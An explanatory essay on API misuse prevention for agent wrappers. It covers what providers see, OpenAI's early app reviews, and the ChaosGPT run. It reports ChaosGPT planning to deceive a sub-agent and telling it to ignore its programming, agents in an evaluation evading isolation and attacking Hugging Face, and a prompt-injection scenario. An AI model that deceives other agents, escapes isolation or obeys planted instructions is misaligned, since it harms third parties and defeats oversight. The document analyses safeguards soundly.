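# Preventing harmful misuse of language model APIs through agent wrappers

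## How a program turns a model API into an agent, and what the provider can see

Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large language models on their own computers and sell access to them. Customers can type into a chat page or use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive its output. A model by itself only produces text. An agent wrapper (developers also say "scaffold" or "harness") is a program that gives the model a goal, carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results to it in a loop. Anyone with a little programming skill can write a wrapper, and anyone can download one. The model, its wrapper and its tools together make an agent.

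Most agents do routine office and programming work. In April 2023 someone gave an agent named ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, but it failed. By 2026 people were using agents to do real harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spies, data thieves and extortionists who ran much of their work through agents. Providers trying to stop such people keep running into dual-use tasks, where a legitimate request and a criminal one can match word for word. Searching a company's network for weak passwords, for example, is a paid audit if the company ordered it and a crime if it didn't. A safeguard that blocks such tasks will also block some honest customers. How well a provider can tell the cases apart depends on what passes through the API.

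### The request and the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the requests that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, sends. Each request starts with a header that normally contains the API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify and bill the account. The header is followed by standing instructions on how the model should behave, then a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The request ends with the conversation so far, which for Codex begins with facts about the user's computer, such as the folder the agent is working in.

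The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A tool call only requests an action. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own". The wrapper reads the tool call, performs the action on the customer's machine and sends a new request with the result attached. It repeats this until the model returns a finished answer, hits a length limit or refuses.

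The API normally keeps no memory between requests, so the wrapper has to resend the whole conversation with each one, which greatly affects what the provider learns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an exception, still in beta, in which the API holds the conversation for a few minutes.

Suppose a bookkeeper has a folder of three scanned invoices with meaningless file names and asks an agent, in one sentence, to sort them by supplier. The wrapper gives the model tools to list a folder, read a file and move a file. The job takes five calls to the API, and each request after the first repeats everything in the previous one.

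| Call | New in the request | What comes back | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, the three tool definitions, the bookkeeper's sentence | A tool call to list the folder | Lists it and finds three files |
| 2 | That tool call and the three file names | Tool calls to read each file | Extracts the text of each invoice |
| 3 | Those tool calls and the full text of the invoices | Tool calls to move each file to a folder named after its supplier | Moves two; the third move fails because the name is already in use |
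| 4 | Those tool calls, two confirmations and an error message | A tool call to move the third file under a new name | Moves it |
| 5 | That tool call and a confirmation | A message: all sorted, one file renamed | Shows the message and stops |

The bookkeeper never pasted in an invoice, yet the provider has received the full text of all three invoices three times. The provider has no direct evidence that any file moved, only confirmations from the wrapper, whose owner can make it send anything. Anthropic also lets customers include earlier model messages that the model never wrote. This has many ordinary uses, but it means that the history in a request may not be accurate. If the folder held stolen mail instead of invoices, the sequence of listing, reading and moving files would look much the same.

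### Longer jobs

Real jobs take far more than five calls. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message. Since each request repeats the contents of the last, the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, and the conversation eventually exceeds the model's context window. Codex then replaces the conversation with a shorter version, so someone who looked only at a late request would not see the early steps in full.

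Wrappers can also add memory and sub-agents to the basic loop. To give an agent memory, the wrapper saves notes in a file or database and includes them in later requests, so the agent can resume a job days later. To use sub-agents, the wrapper starts separate conversations for parts of the job and passes the results back to the main one. Auto-GPT, the free wrapper underneath ChaosGPT, already offered web search, stored memory and several model instances in parallel, according to the forum post *ChaosGPT* (2023).

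A wrapper can ask its user to approve each action, or it can run unattended. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. The median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026. Unattended running is therefore a poor sign of bad intent, because experienced, honest users often do it.

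Claude Code and Codex are ready-made coding agents, which write and run code. Their most important tool runs commands on the user's computer, which lets them do most of what a person could do at the same keyboard, so an attacker doesn't need to build a special wrapper. Codex also isn't tied to one provider. Its program is public, and Bolin explains that users can point it at any service that accepts requests in the same format.

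Providers run some of the loop themselves. Anthropic's servers run its web search and code execution tools and return the results, and the company also sells an agent whose whole wrapper runs on infrastructure it manages. In those cases the provider can see what happened directly. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool use on its API involves tools that customers define and run themselves.

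### What reaches the provider

The provider receives the whole request, which contains the instructions, the tool definitions, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days. These may include prompts, responses and the labels its automatic detectors attached to them. OpenAI also holds account details, billing information and usage statistics. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* for consumers lists the name, email address and phone number given at sign-up, payment information, device type and IP address, which gives a rough location.

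However, some business customers have an arrangement under which the provider discards the contents of their requests after processing them. Banks and hospitals want this because they handle confidential data. The provider then cannot review past requests, and by the summer of 2026 both companies had decided that this was a serious gap. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction once and then discarding it is not enough. Starting with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its strongest models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to customers who reach those models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, with a temporary exemption for eligible businesses.

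In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system meant to keep the company's promise of no retention. Software compares related interactions while the stored text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see an alert's category and severity but can't read the text that triggered it. Anthropic has since announced a similar system. Both designs rely on the customer to investigate, which works for a bank whose key was stolen but works badly when the customer is the attacker.

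### What does not

The provider has only the user's word for their purpose. A user can write that a test is authorised, but nothing in the request proves it.

Providers also have trouble linking separate requests. Each request includes the history of its own conversation, but a sub-agent or a new conversation starts a new thread. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions, although it can do so for Claude Code because it makes the wrapper. Its researchers therefore had Claude rate a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API one at a time. One of the riskiest clusters involved hiding code that steals API keys inside software that looked legitimate, but the researchers believed that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations. They also saw models ordering financial trades and could not determine whether anyone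 had executed them. Claude's ratings did not separate real actions from tests, and privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the underlying data themselves.

The provider may also not know who is using the agent. If a company builds a writing assistant on the API, the key identifies only the company, because all of its users share one account. Providers partly address this with safety identifiers, scrambled codes that each stand for one end user without revealing a name. Vercel, which relays requests to several providers, explains in *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can use these codes to act against one abuser without affecting the customer's other traffic. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but does not require them. Stolen keys are a worse problem because they identify the victim of the theft. Anthropic reports that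 one attacker worked for about three weeks using a key stolen in an earlier break-in.

Finally, each provider sees only the traffic sent to its own models. A wrapper can send the planning to one company's model and the programming to another's, so neither company sees the whole task. It can also leave results out of what it sends. If a model writes a script and the user runs it a week later on a different machine, the provider has a record of the script but not of its use.

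### Harm that somebody intends

Misuse here means harm that the person directing the model intends. Agents built the same way can also cause harm that nobody asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate during a hacking evaluation, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

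An outsider can also hijack an agent by planting text where the agent will read it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic lists hijacking other people's agents among the methods of opportunistic criminals. One of the bookkeeper's invoices might contain an instruction to send the other invoices to a stranger. If the agent had an email tool and the model followed the instruction, the bookkeeper would be the victim, even though every request came from the bookkeeper's account. The person who planted the text intends harm but isn't the provider's customer.

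Which remedies make sense depends on whether the customer intends harm. Checking identities and closing accounts can stop a malicious customer, but these measures do nothing about an honest customer's agent that goes wrong. For such an agent, the model's training and the limits on its tools matter more. Monitoring can help in both cases.

### Where someone can stop it

A provider can first try to prevent misuse at sign-up, when it decides who gets an API key and what they must provide to get one. OpenAI advises companies that build on its API to make their own users register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. These checks don't catch someone who uses another person's key.

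The model may refuse a request, and Anthropic's API reports the refusal to the wrapper along with the category of policy involved. But a model that refuses a request in chat may still act on it when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five downloadable models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, 10 to 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available.

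A classifier is an automatic detector, separate from the model's refusals, that labels requests or outputs as allowed or forbidden. It can halt a response before the wrapper receives any of it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes holding back the text of a suspicious answer while further checks run. A monitor judges a whole session or account, during the activity or afterwards, which is why the arguments over stored data matter so much for monitoring.

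Providers can ban accounts based on what monitors or investigators find. Anthropic closed 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. OpenAI acts in stages. An organisation whose requests repeatedly cross a high risk threshold gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. If the organisation has supplied safety identifiers, OpenAI can block the individual end user instead. After a ban, the wrapper can still be used with another API key or another provider.

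After that, stopping the attack is up to the victim. Patched software, strong login checks and alarms on unusual traffic work regardless of which model an attacker uses. They also don't require anyone to guess the purpose of a request, because the owner of a network knows whether it ordered a security test.

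## Case-by-case approval of API uses, 2020 to 2022

From 2020 until the autumn of 2022, OpenAI asked customers what they were building and approved each program before the public could use it. Providers now learn what a customer's program does mainly by monitoring its traffic.

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, open only to customers it had accepted (OpenAI, 2020). The API ran models from the GPT-3 family, which took in text and continued it. These models couldn't use tools, so the main worry was that people would use them to produce harmful text in bulk. OpenAI promised to cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). By the time it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft that September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API (OpenAI, 2020).

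### Review before launch

Developers admitted to the beta could experiment, but they needed a second approval, which OpenAI called a production review, to launch a product. OpenAI staff asked whether the company currently supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. Tingiris (2021) warned in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, that the only way to find out whether OpenAI would allow an app was to submit it. According to the handbook's section *Going live*, an app needed approval once more than five people used it, even if they were all colleagues. A developer who skipped the review could lose the API key without warning. On the application form, OpenAI asked for a LinkedIn profile, a video of the app and plans for growth, according to the section *Completing the pre-launch review request*.

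Open-endedness counted heavily against an application because OpenAI considered tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject especially easy to misuse. It preferred apps that kept a person in the loop, restricted who could log in, filtered the output or stuck to one topic. OpenAI generally allowed keyword extraction, prohibited spam generation, and reviewed tools for writing social media posts case by case. It did not allow open-ended chatbots. According to *Is it allowed if I use the API*, an answer on OpenAI's developer forum, this was because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or turn to it for medical or legal advice.

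OpenAI also limited output length, capping one kind of writing tool at 30 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per output, or about two sentences. In another forum thread, *Content Completer requirements library*, a developer complained that an established competitor's product wrote whole paragraphs. OpenAI replied that some apps had older approvals, some came from selected partners, and many used other companies' models for certain features. A newcomer with equally good safeguards could therefore get a different answer.

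OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that by 25 March 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 and the API was producing 4.5 billion words a day. A team could review that many apps individually but could not read that much text, so OpenAI also made developers add safety measures such as rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given period. It also ran a filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and set it to err on the side of caution, knowing that it would wrongly flag more legitimate text.

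### Structured access

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. Sales would help pay for research, the model was too large for most people to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI could withdraw API access but could not recall a published model.

*Structured Access* (2022), by Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, developed the point about misuse into a general theory. Structured access means letting people use a model while withholding the files they would need to copy or alter it. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

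Under the theory, developers need use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can build these into the model or into the procedures around it. For example, a developer that didn't want its model diagnosing patients could strip medicine from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who planned to use it for diagnosis. The developer also has to stop users from undoing these controls, such as by retraining the model. Undoing them is much easier to prevent when the model stays on the developer's own servers.

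Shevlane considers publishing only part of a system a poor substitute for controlled access, because it shuts out people who know too little to use the technology and doesn't limit what everyone else can do with it. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a 2019 chatbot whose replies could be offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't use the model or found replacement code online and had the complete system.

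One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubts that publishing models spreads power very widely. Publishing them leaves each person free to use the technology but gives nobody a say over how others use it, and the main beneficiaries may be people who are already powerful. An employee, for instance, can't use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. This argument is persuasive for tools that require authority to use, but less so for a text generator, which a lone developer can use as easily as a large firm. Outside rules for access were also only a proposal, and the developers complaining on the forum were dealing only with OpenAI.

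Approval in advance also works only if a reviewer can tell from a description what an application will do. A reviewer can do this for Shevlane's example of an acceptable app, a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics, because the developer has decided what the app is for. The developer puts each user's question into a fixed template of sample questions and answers, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about politics, in the hope that the model will follow the pattern. The provider could later notice from the prompts if the developer made the chatbot more open-ended than promised. A description is less useful the more an app leaves to its users, and one of the best-known early apps left nearly everything to them.

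### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text game made by Latitude, a startup in Utah. The player types any action, and a language model writes what happens next. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, featured the game in its marketing, and exempted Latitude from the filters that most customers had to use. More than 20,000 people played each day, and many wrote sexual stories about adults, which Latitude allowed.

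OpenAI said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were getting it to write sexual scenes involving children. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *OpenAI and Filters*, however, Latitude says it learned that players were publishing such stories and was the one to raise the issue with OpenAI. According to Latitude, OpenAI then let it choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude built its own. Utah Business reports that Latitude first tested the filter on 26 April without telling its players.

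Altman was right that the decision was easy, but it was hard to enforce. Players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning. VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and another in which the game wouldn't let a mother hug her children goodbye. Players also posted examples of banned material that the filter had missed. Screenshots from angry players are a skewed sample and can't be used to estimate an error rate. Still, Latitude later conceded that false positives had made it difficult to write stories, even for players who understood the rules.

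Some of the banned players hadn't written the offending text. The game could produce it unprompted because Latitude had trained its version of the model on data that contained such material. Latitude says OpenAI's underlying model had learned from some as well. The filter could detect forbidden content but couldn't tell whether the player or the game had introduced it.

Players objected to the loss of privacy as much as to the errors. To stay within OpenAI's rules, Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might also read the player's other stories. In May, about 100 excerpts appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor who was labelling text for OpenAI's own effort to detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without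 its knowledge or permission.

OpenAI and Latitude settled on a new approach in August 2021. Latitude stopped having people read private stories. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that when a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would now send the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. Players got slower replies but fewer wrong flags. OpenAI's filter now applied only to what OpenAI's model wrote, and Latitude decided what to do with everything else.

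### Project December

Nobody in the AI Dungeon case defended the material OpenAI wanted removed, but people disagreed about whether Project December was harmful at all.

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, built the site in the summer of 2020 using a borrowed beta-testing credential. Visitors could chat with Samantha, a friendly chatbot that ran on GPT-3, or design their own characters. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* reprints part of a San Francisco Chronicle story about one of these characters, with notes by the reporter, Jason Fagone. In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a writer in Canada, paid five dollars for an account and created a chatbot that imitated his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. Barbeau said the conversations helped him, and Fagone believed him. Fagone also observed that the dead can't consent to being imitated, and that bad actors could use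 GPT-3 to impersonate real people.

OpenAI's rules clearly disallowed open-ended chatbots. When the company learned of the site, according to Futurism, it told Rohrer to either dilute the project to prevent possible misuse or shut it down. It also wanted a monitoring tool, but NDTV reports that Rohrer refused because he thought it would invade his users' privacy. On 1 September 2021 he posted OpenAI's email on Twitter as "Samantha's death sentence" and called the company's staff "unimaginative, uncurious people". Nine days later, The Next Web (2021) took OpenAI's side and dismissed the chatbot as a "silly little snake oil project".

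OpenAI was deciding in advance, so it had to act on what users might do. Barbeau and a malicious impersonator would both describe a real person and have the model speak as that person, so banning the feature stops both. Monitoring might have distinguished them, but it would have exposed conversations that people like Barbeau had good reason to keep private.

### Open sign-up

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list, letting developers in supported countries sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI credited the change to progress with its safeguards. It continued to review individual apps. Its announcement mentions reviewing applications before they go live, and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that developers still needed approval for another eleven months. Reporters weren't sure at the time whether the reviews would continue, and IT Pro's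 *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reports that OpenAI didn't reply when asked.

The announcement came with a list of prohibited content, including hate, harassment, spam, deception and malware. OpenAI also prohibited all adult content, even for acceptable uses, because its system could not yet "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". Latitude had struggled all summer to block one kind of sexual story while allowing the rest.

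*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which OpenAI published on 3 March after more than a year of experience with real customers, compares the misuse the company had expected with the misuse it found. OpenAI had expected people to mass-produce misleading political content for influence operations and to write malware with Codex, which was then a code-writing model rather than today's coding agent. It stopped hundreds of actors who wanted to use GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection around the threats it foresaw, and it admits that it took longer to act in some cases where it had no clear policy.

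OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. Developers found this frustrating, and a pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. The company came to think that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater risk.

This covers only the people OpenAI caught, and the company gave no breakdown by type of misuse. A spammer who sends the same pitch thousands of times is easier to spot than a careful propagandist. The account is therefore good evidence that petty misuse was common, but it does little to show that influence operations were rare. It also shows that advance approval is limited, because reviewers can ask only about the kinds of misuse they have thought of.

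On 25 October 2022 OpenAI let developers launch without waiting for approval, provided they followed its policies. On 9 November it stopped asking them to register their applications and said it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. A developer's forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company's explanation that this would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". Whether the change prevented more misuse depended on how well OpenAI could recognise a harmful program from its traffic.

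Under the old system, OpenAI had a description of each approved app, a named developer and a stated plan for dealing with misuse, and it could compare the app's requests with what the developer had promised. Without registration, it had only an account and its requests, and had to work out a program's purpose after it was running. OpenAI has since brought back vetting for some users, such as security professionals and companies that resell direct access to its models, but most developers, including those who build agent wrappers, can still launch a program without first telling OpenAI what it will do. Wrapper developers often couldn't say in advance, because whoever runs the program sets its goal.

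## Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT, spring 2023

Auto-GPT was one of the first agent wrappers to reach a mass audience. Its author, Toran Bruce Richards, ran Significant Gravitas, an Edinburgh company that tried to apply software techniques from video games to other fields. According to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, he uploaded the program to GitHub on 30 March 2023. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* dates an earlier version, EntrepreneurGPT, to 16 March, but few people noticed it until Richards posted a demonstration on the 30th.

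Richards originally wanted an agent that would email him the day's AI news. Fast Company reports that he realised language models struggled with tasks that needed long-term planning, so he built Auto-GPT to address that.

Auto-GPT extended the plain API by running GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in a loop and connecting it to web search, popular websites, a memory and file storage. The user typed in a name, a role and some goals, and the model chose the steps. On 1 April, Richards announced in a post reprinted by Gizmodo that Auto-GPT could also write and run Python programs. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, compared one call to the model with one computer instruction and said that people could now string such calls together into programs. His post of 2 April set off a rush of interest. The next day Auto-GPT topped GitHub's worldwide trending list, and by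 12 April it had more than 33,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes.

Richards made the program wait after each action for the user to type an approval. Users could turn this off with "continuous mode", but the project's instruction page, *Auto-GPT*, advised against it and warned that it was potentially dangerous. The page also made users responsible for whatever the program did. At that point the page described Auto-GPT as a tool for running businesses to increase their net worth. A later version describes the program as pursuing "whatever goal you set".

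Everyone who ran Auto-GPT had to supply their own OpenAI key, so OpenAI saw many separate customers who each seemed to be running a private program. OpenAI had dropped its approval rules for apps the previous autumn, but they would have been hard to apply anyway because they covered apps with more than five users, and a wrapper on someone's laptop has only one.

Kahn warned on 15 April that people could use such programs for cyberattacks, fraud and misinformation, because the programs could write and execute code. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist Kahn interviewed, thought the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI. By then, someone had already used Auto-GPT to run ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity.

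### The run

On 5 April an anonymous user posted a YouTube video, about 25 minutes long, titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". According to Know Your Meme, the video's description called ChaosGPT a modified version of Auto-GPT that used the official OpenAI API.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the user gave the agent the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) lists the agent's five goals: to wipe out the human race, rule the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever. Each goal came with a motive, such as causing chaos for its own amusement. The video shows continuous mode switched on, the warning about it, and the user confirming.

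Auto-GPT had the model write out its reasoning before each action, so viewers could follow the run step by step. The model began by writing that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Futurism reprints its plan to search Google for them, write an article about the results, and work the weapons into its long-term strategy. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The model then wrote that it should tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

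Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the fullest early account, reports that ChaosGPT started a sub-agent on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to do more research on weapons. The sub-agent answered that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT drew up a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

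According to The Decoder, ChaosGPT turned to Twitter because the model had generated a plan to gain power before seeking a weapon like the Tsar Bomba, and the plan identified manipulating people, within the law, as the best way to do so. In one of its first tweets, ChaosGPT called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and promised to eliminate them. In another, it asked what would happen if it got a Tsar Bomba. When Vice wrote about the run, these two tweets were its only effect on the world, and the account had 19 followers.

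Press coverage brought a larger audience. Within a week the video had more than 119,000 views, and one of the tweets had more than 400 likes. On 9 April the account began trying to recruit internet personalities. Twitter later banned the account, according to a user in *ChaosGPT*, the OpenAI developer forum thread about the experiment.

Reports disagree about which model ran ChaosGPT's main loop. The Decoder says it was GPT-3.5. IFLScience describes ChaosGPT as based on Auto-GPT, "driven by GPT-4", and a user on the OpenAI forum also thought it used mostly GPT-4. Either was possible, because Auto-GPT normally used GPT-4 for the main work and GPT-3.5 to summarise files, but had a GPT-3.5-only mode for people without access to GPT-4. The Decoder's statement is somewhat better evidence because IFLScience was quoting a general description of Auto-GPT, although The Decoder doesn't explain how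 it knew. If The Decoder is right, the run is weak evidence of what the best model of the time could have done.

### Why it did no harm

The simplest explanation for ChaosGPT's failure is that the model planned badly. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that such agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their mistakes. ChaosGPT read about a bomb, but its plan included no steps for getting one. A user on the OpenAI forum thought it was making a villain's classic mistakes, perhaps because models learn about world domination mostly from films and cartoons.

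The Center for AI Safety said that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons, so the most it could do was tweet about them. This is clearly right for nuclear weapons, since a much better planner on the same laptop would also have lacked the means. It is less convincing for computer crime. According to the video, ChaosGPT's tools included web browsing, reading and writing files, contacting other GPT agents and running code, and breaking into computer systems doesn't take much more than that. Another forum user was unworried because most critical systems have passwords and the agent had no advantage over an ordinary hacker. But that argument depends on the agent's skill, and models became more skilled. By 2025, criminals were doing real damage with agents that also worked by running code.

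Safeguards did the least to prevent harm. The user had turned off Auto-GPT's own safeguard, the approval step. The only clear refusal in the reports came from the sub-agent, and it only left ChaosGPT without a research assistant. The main model accepted its role and goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says that the project bypassed GPT-4's safety filters, but Vice describes the model as simply complying. The model's concern for staying within the law may have been another effect of its safety training or a result of Auto-GPT's standing instructions.

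OpenAI could have stopped the run at any moment by disabling the API key. There is no public record that it did, though it may have closed the account quietly. Vice, Futurism and The Decoder report no response from the company, and nobody in the forum thread speaks for it. The tweets of 9 April suggest that the agent was still running four days after the video appeared, although a person could have written them. Twitter is the only company reported to have acted, and its ban stopped the publicity but did not affect the agent's access to a model.

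The planning failed so early that the run never tested the other barriers. ChaosGPT didn't try to break into anything, so nobody learned whether it could have, or whether OpenAI would have noticed.

### One willing person

Many people took ChaosGPT seriously despite its failure because it was so easy to start. The Center for AI Safety argued in its newsletter that if somebody one day builds AI capable of severe harm, "it only takes one person to ask it to cause that harm". It called this an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each take an action alone, so the least cautious of them decides whether it happens.

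If *n* people have access to a tool and each independently has a probability *p* of using it for destruction, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose 33,000 people had access to Auto-GPT, the number who had starred it by 12 April, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of telling it to destroy humanity. The chance that at least one would do so is about 96 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but somebody did give Auto-GPT that goal within six days of its release.

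Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues make the same argument at greater length. They call ChaosGPT "merely a warning", because it couldn't make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. As evidence that some people are willing to attempt mass murder, they cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 it released poison gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. They add that some people might release a dangerous agent out of ideology, or because they have grown attached to an AI and want it to be free. Others might be reckless. For example, a research team could publish a biology model to speed up medicine, and somebody could use it to make a weapon.

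I find no good reason to doubt the premise that a willing person exists.

A harmful request to an agent leads to harm only if the model complies, the agent succeeds, and everyone defending the target fails. When the person uses the model through an API, they also need an account, which the provider can close. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend controlled access through cloud services and identity checks for customers. These measures work only while capable models are available solely through providers. Nathan Benaich, an investor whom Kahn interviewed, already expected that agents might one day run on free models as good as GPT-4.

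### The stunt objection

Many people who watched the video thought it was a joke. Users on the OpenAI forum called it clickbait, compared it to a character from *South Park* and asked whether ChaosGPT was even running. One said it was closer to a troll bot than a hacker.

The run was close to worthless as a measurement. One anonymous person ran a modified program once, on a model that nobody has firmly identified, and chose what to show. The goals had no intermediate steps that an observer could score, so a slightly better agent and a slightly worse one would both have failed in the same way. The tweets also prove little, because posting to Twitter wasn't among the tools the video listed. The agent may have posted them through its browser or its code, or the user may have posted them by hand.

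A reply to the forum post *“GPT agents” are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?* accepts most of this but still sees a reason to worry. It compares people alarmed by ChaosGPT to the audience said to have run from a film of an approaching train in 1895 because they mistook the image for the real thing. ChaosGPT talked about destroying the world but had effectively no chance of doing so. Unlike a filmed train, though, which will never hit anybody, the mechanism behind ChaosGPT was harmless only for the time being.

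The video is poor evidence of what agents could do in April 2023, but the argument about one willing person doesn't depend on that. It requires only somebody who will type in the goal, and even someone joking shows how easy that is. The joke does weaken Futurism's view that the human motives behind the experiment were the worrying part, because nobody knows what those motives were, and someone who wanted to destroy humanity would have had little reason to post the attempt on YouTube.

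### Blocking requests that state a destructive goal

A provider could block any request that states a goal like ChaosGPT's, but in this case that would have prevented only two tweets and a popular video. Such a filter would almost certainly have caught this user, who wrote the goal in plain English. It would also have had many chances to do so, because a wrapper resends its instructions with each request.

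The same filter would also stop people with good reasons to write such things. A novelist might ask for a chapter narrated by a machine that wants to wipe out humanity. A game designer might give the same goal to a villain players can talk to, and would have to put it in the character's standing instructions, the same place ChaosGPT's user put it.

Safety researchers also need such instructions. *Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (2025) tested models under instructions to be loyal to humans and under instructions to act as a malevolent AI whose goal was to destroy them. The researchers wrote the opening of a passage in an AI's voice and had the model continue it. Blocking instructions that state a harmful goal would have prevented the hostile half of the experiment, so the researchers could not have compared the two. The block might also have missed some of the worst results, because some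 openings mention no plan to kill anyone and the model adds one in its continuation.

A filter can also mistake text that forbids something for text that requests it. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer posting as jungwuk described losing an account without warning. The developer suspected that the filter had reacted to instructions that named such material in order to prohibit it. Nobody in the thread confirmed this. A filter for destructive goals could make the same error with an agent whose instructions tell it never to harm humanity. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies let users contest a decision they think is mistaken, but a business whose product has stopped working must wait for an answer.

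The filter's larger weakness is that it misses users who don't state a harmful goal. Without its five goals, ChaosGPT's run consists of a search for powerful weapons, a news article about a Soviet bomb, some notes and a few unpleasant tweets. Everything except the tweets could come from a pupil researching a history essay. Agents also divide up their work, and a sub-agent that receives only a request to summarise articles about the Tsar Bomba has no reason to refuse.

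Serious offenders rarely need to state a destructive goal or ask a model to play an evil AI. The fraud, cyberattacks and misinformation that Kahn warned about all break down into ordinary-looking tasks, such as writing a persuasive email or checking a server for weaknesses. The filter would therefore mostly catch people who are joking, writing fiction or doing research, along with the occasional malicious person careless enough to state their goal.

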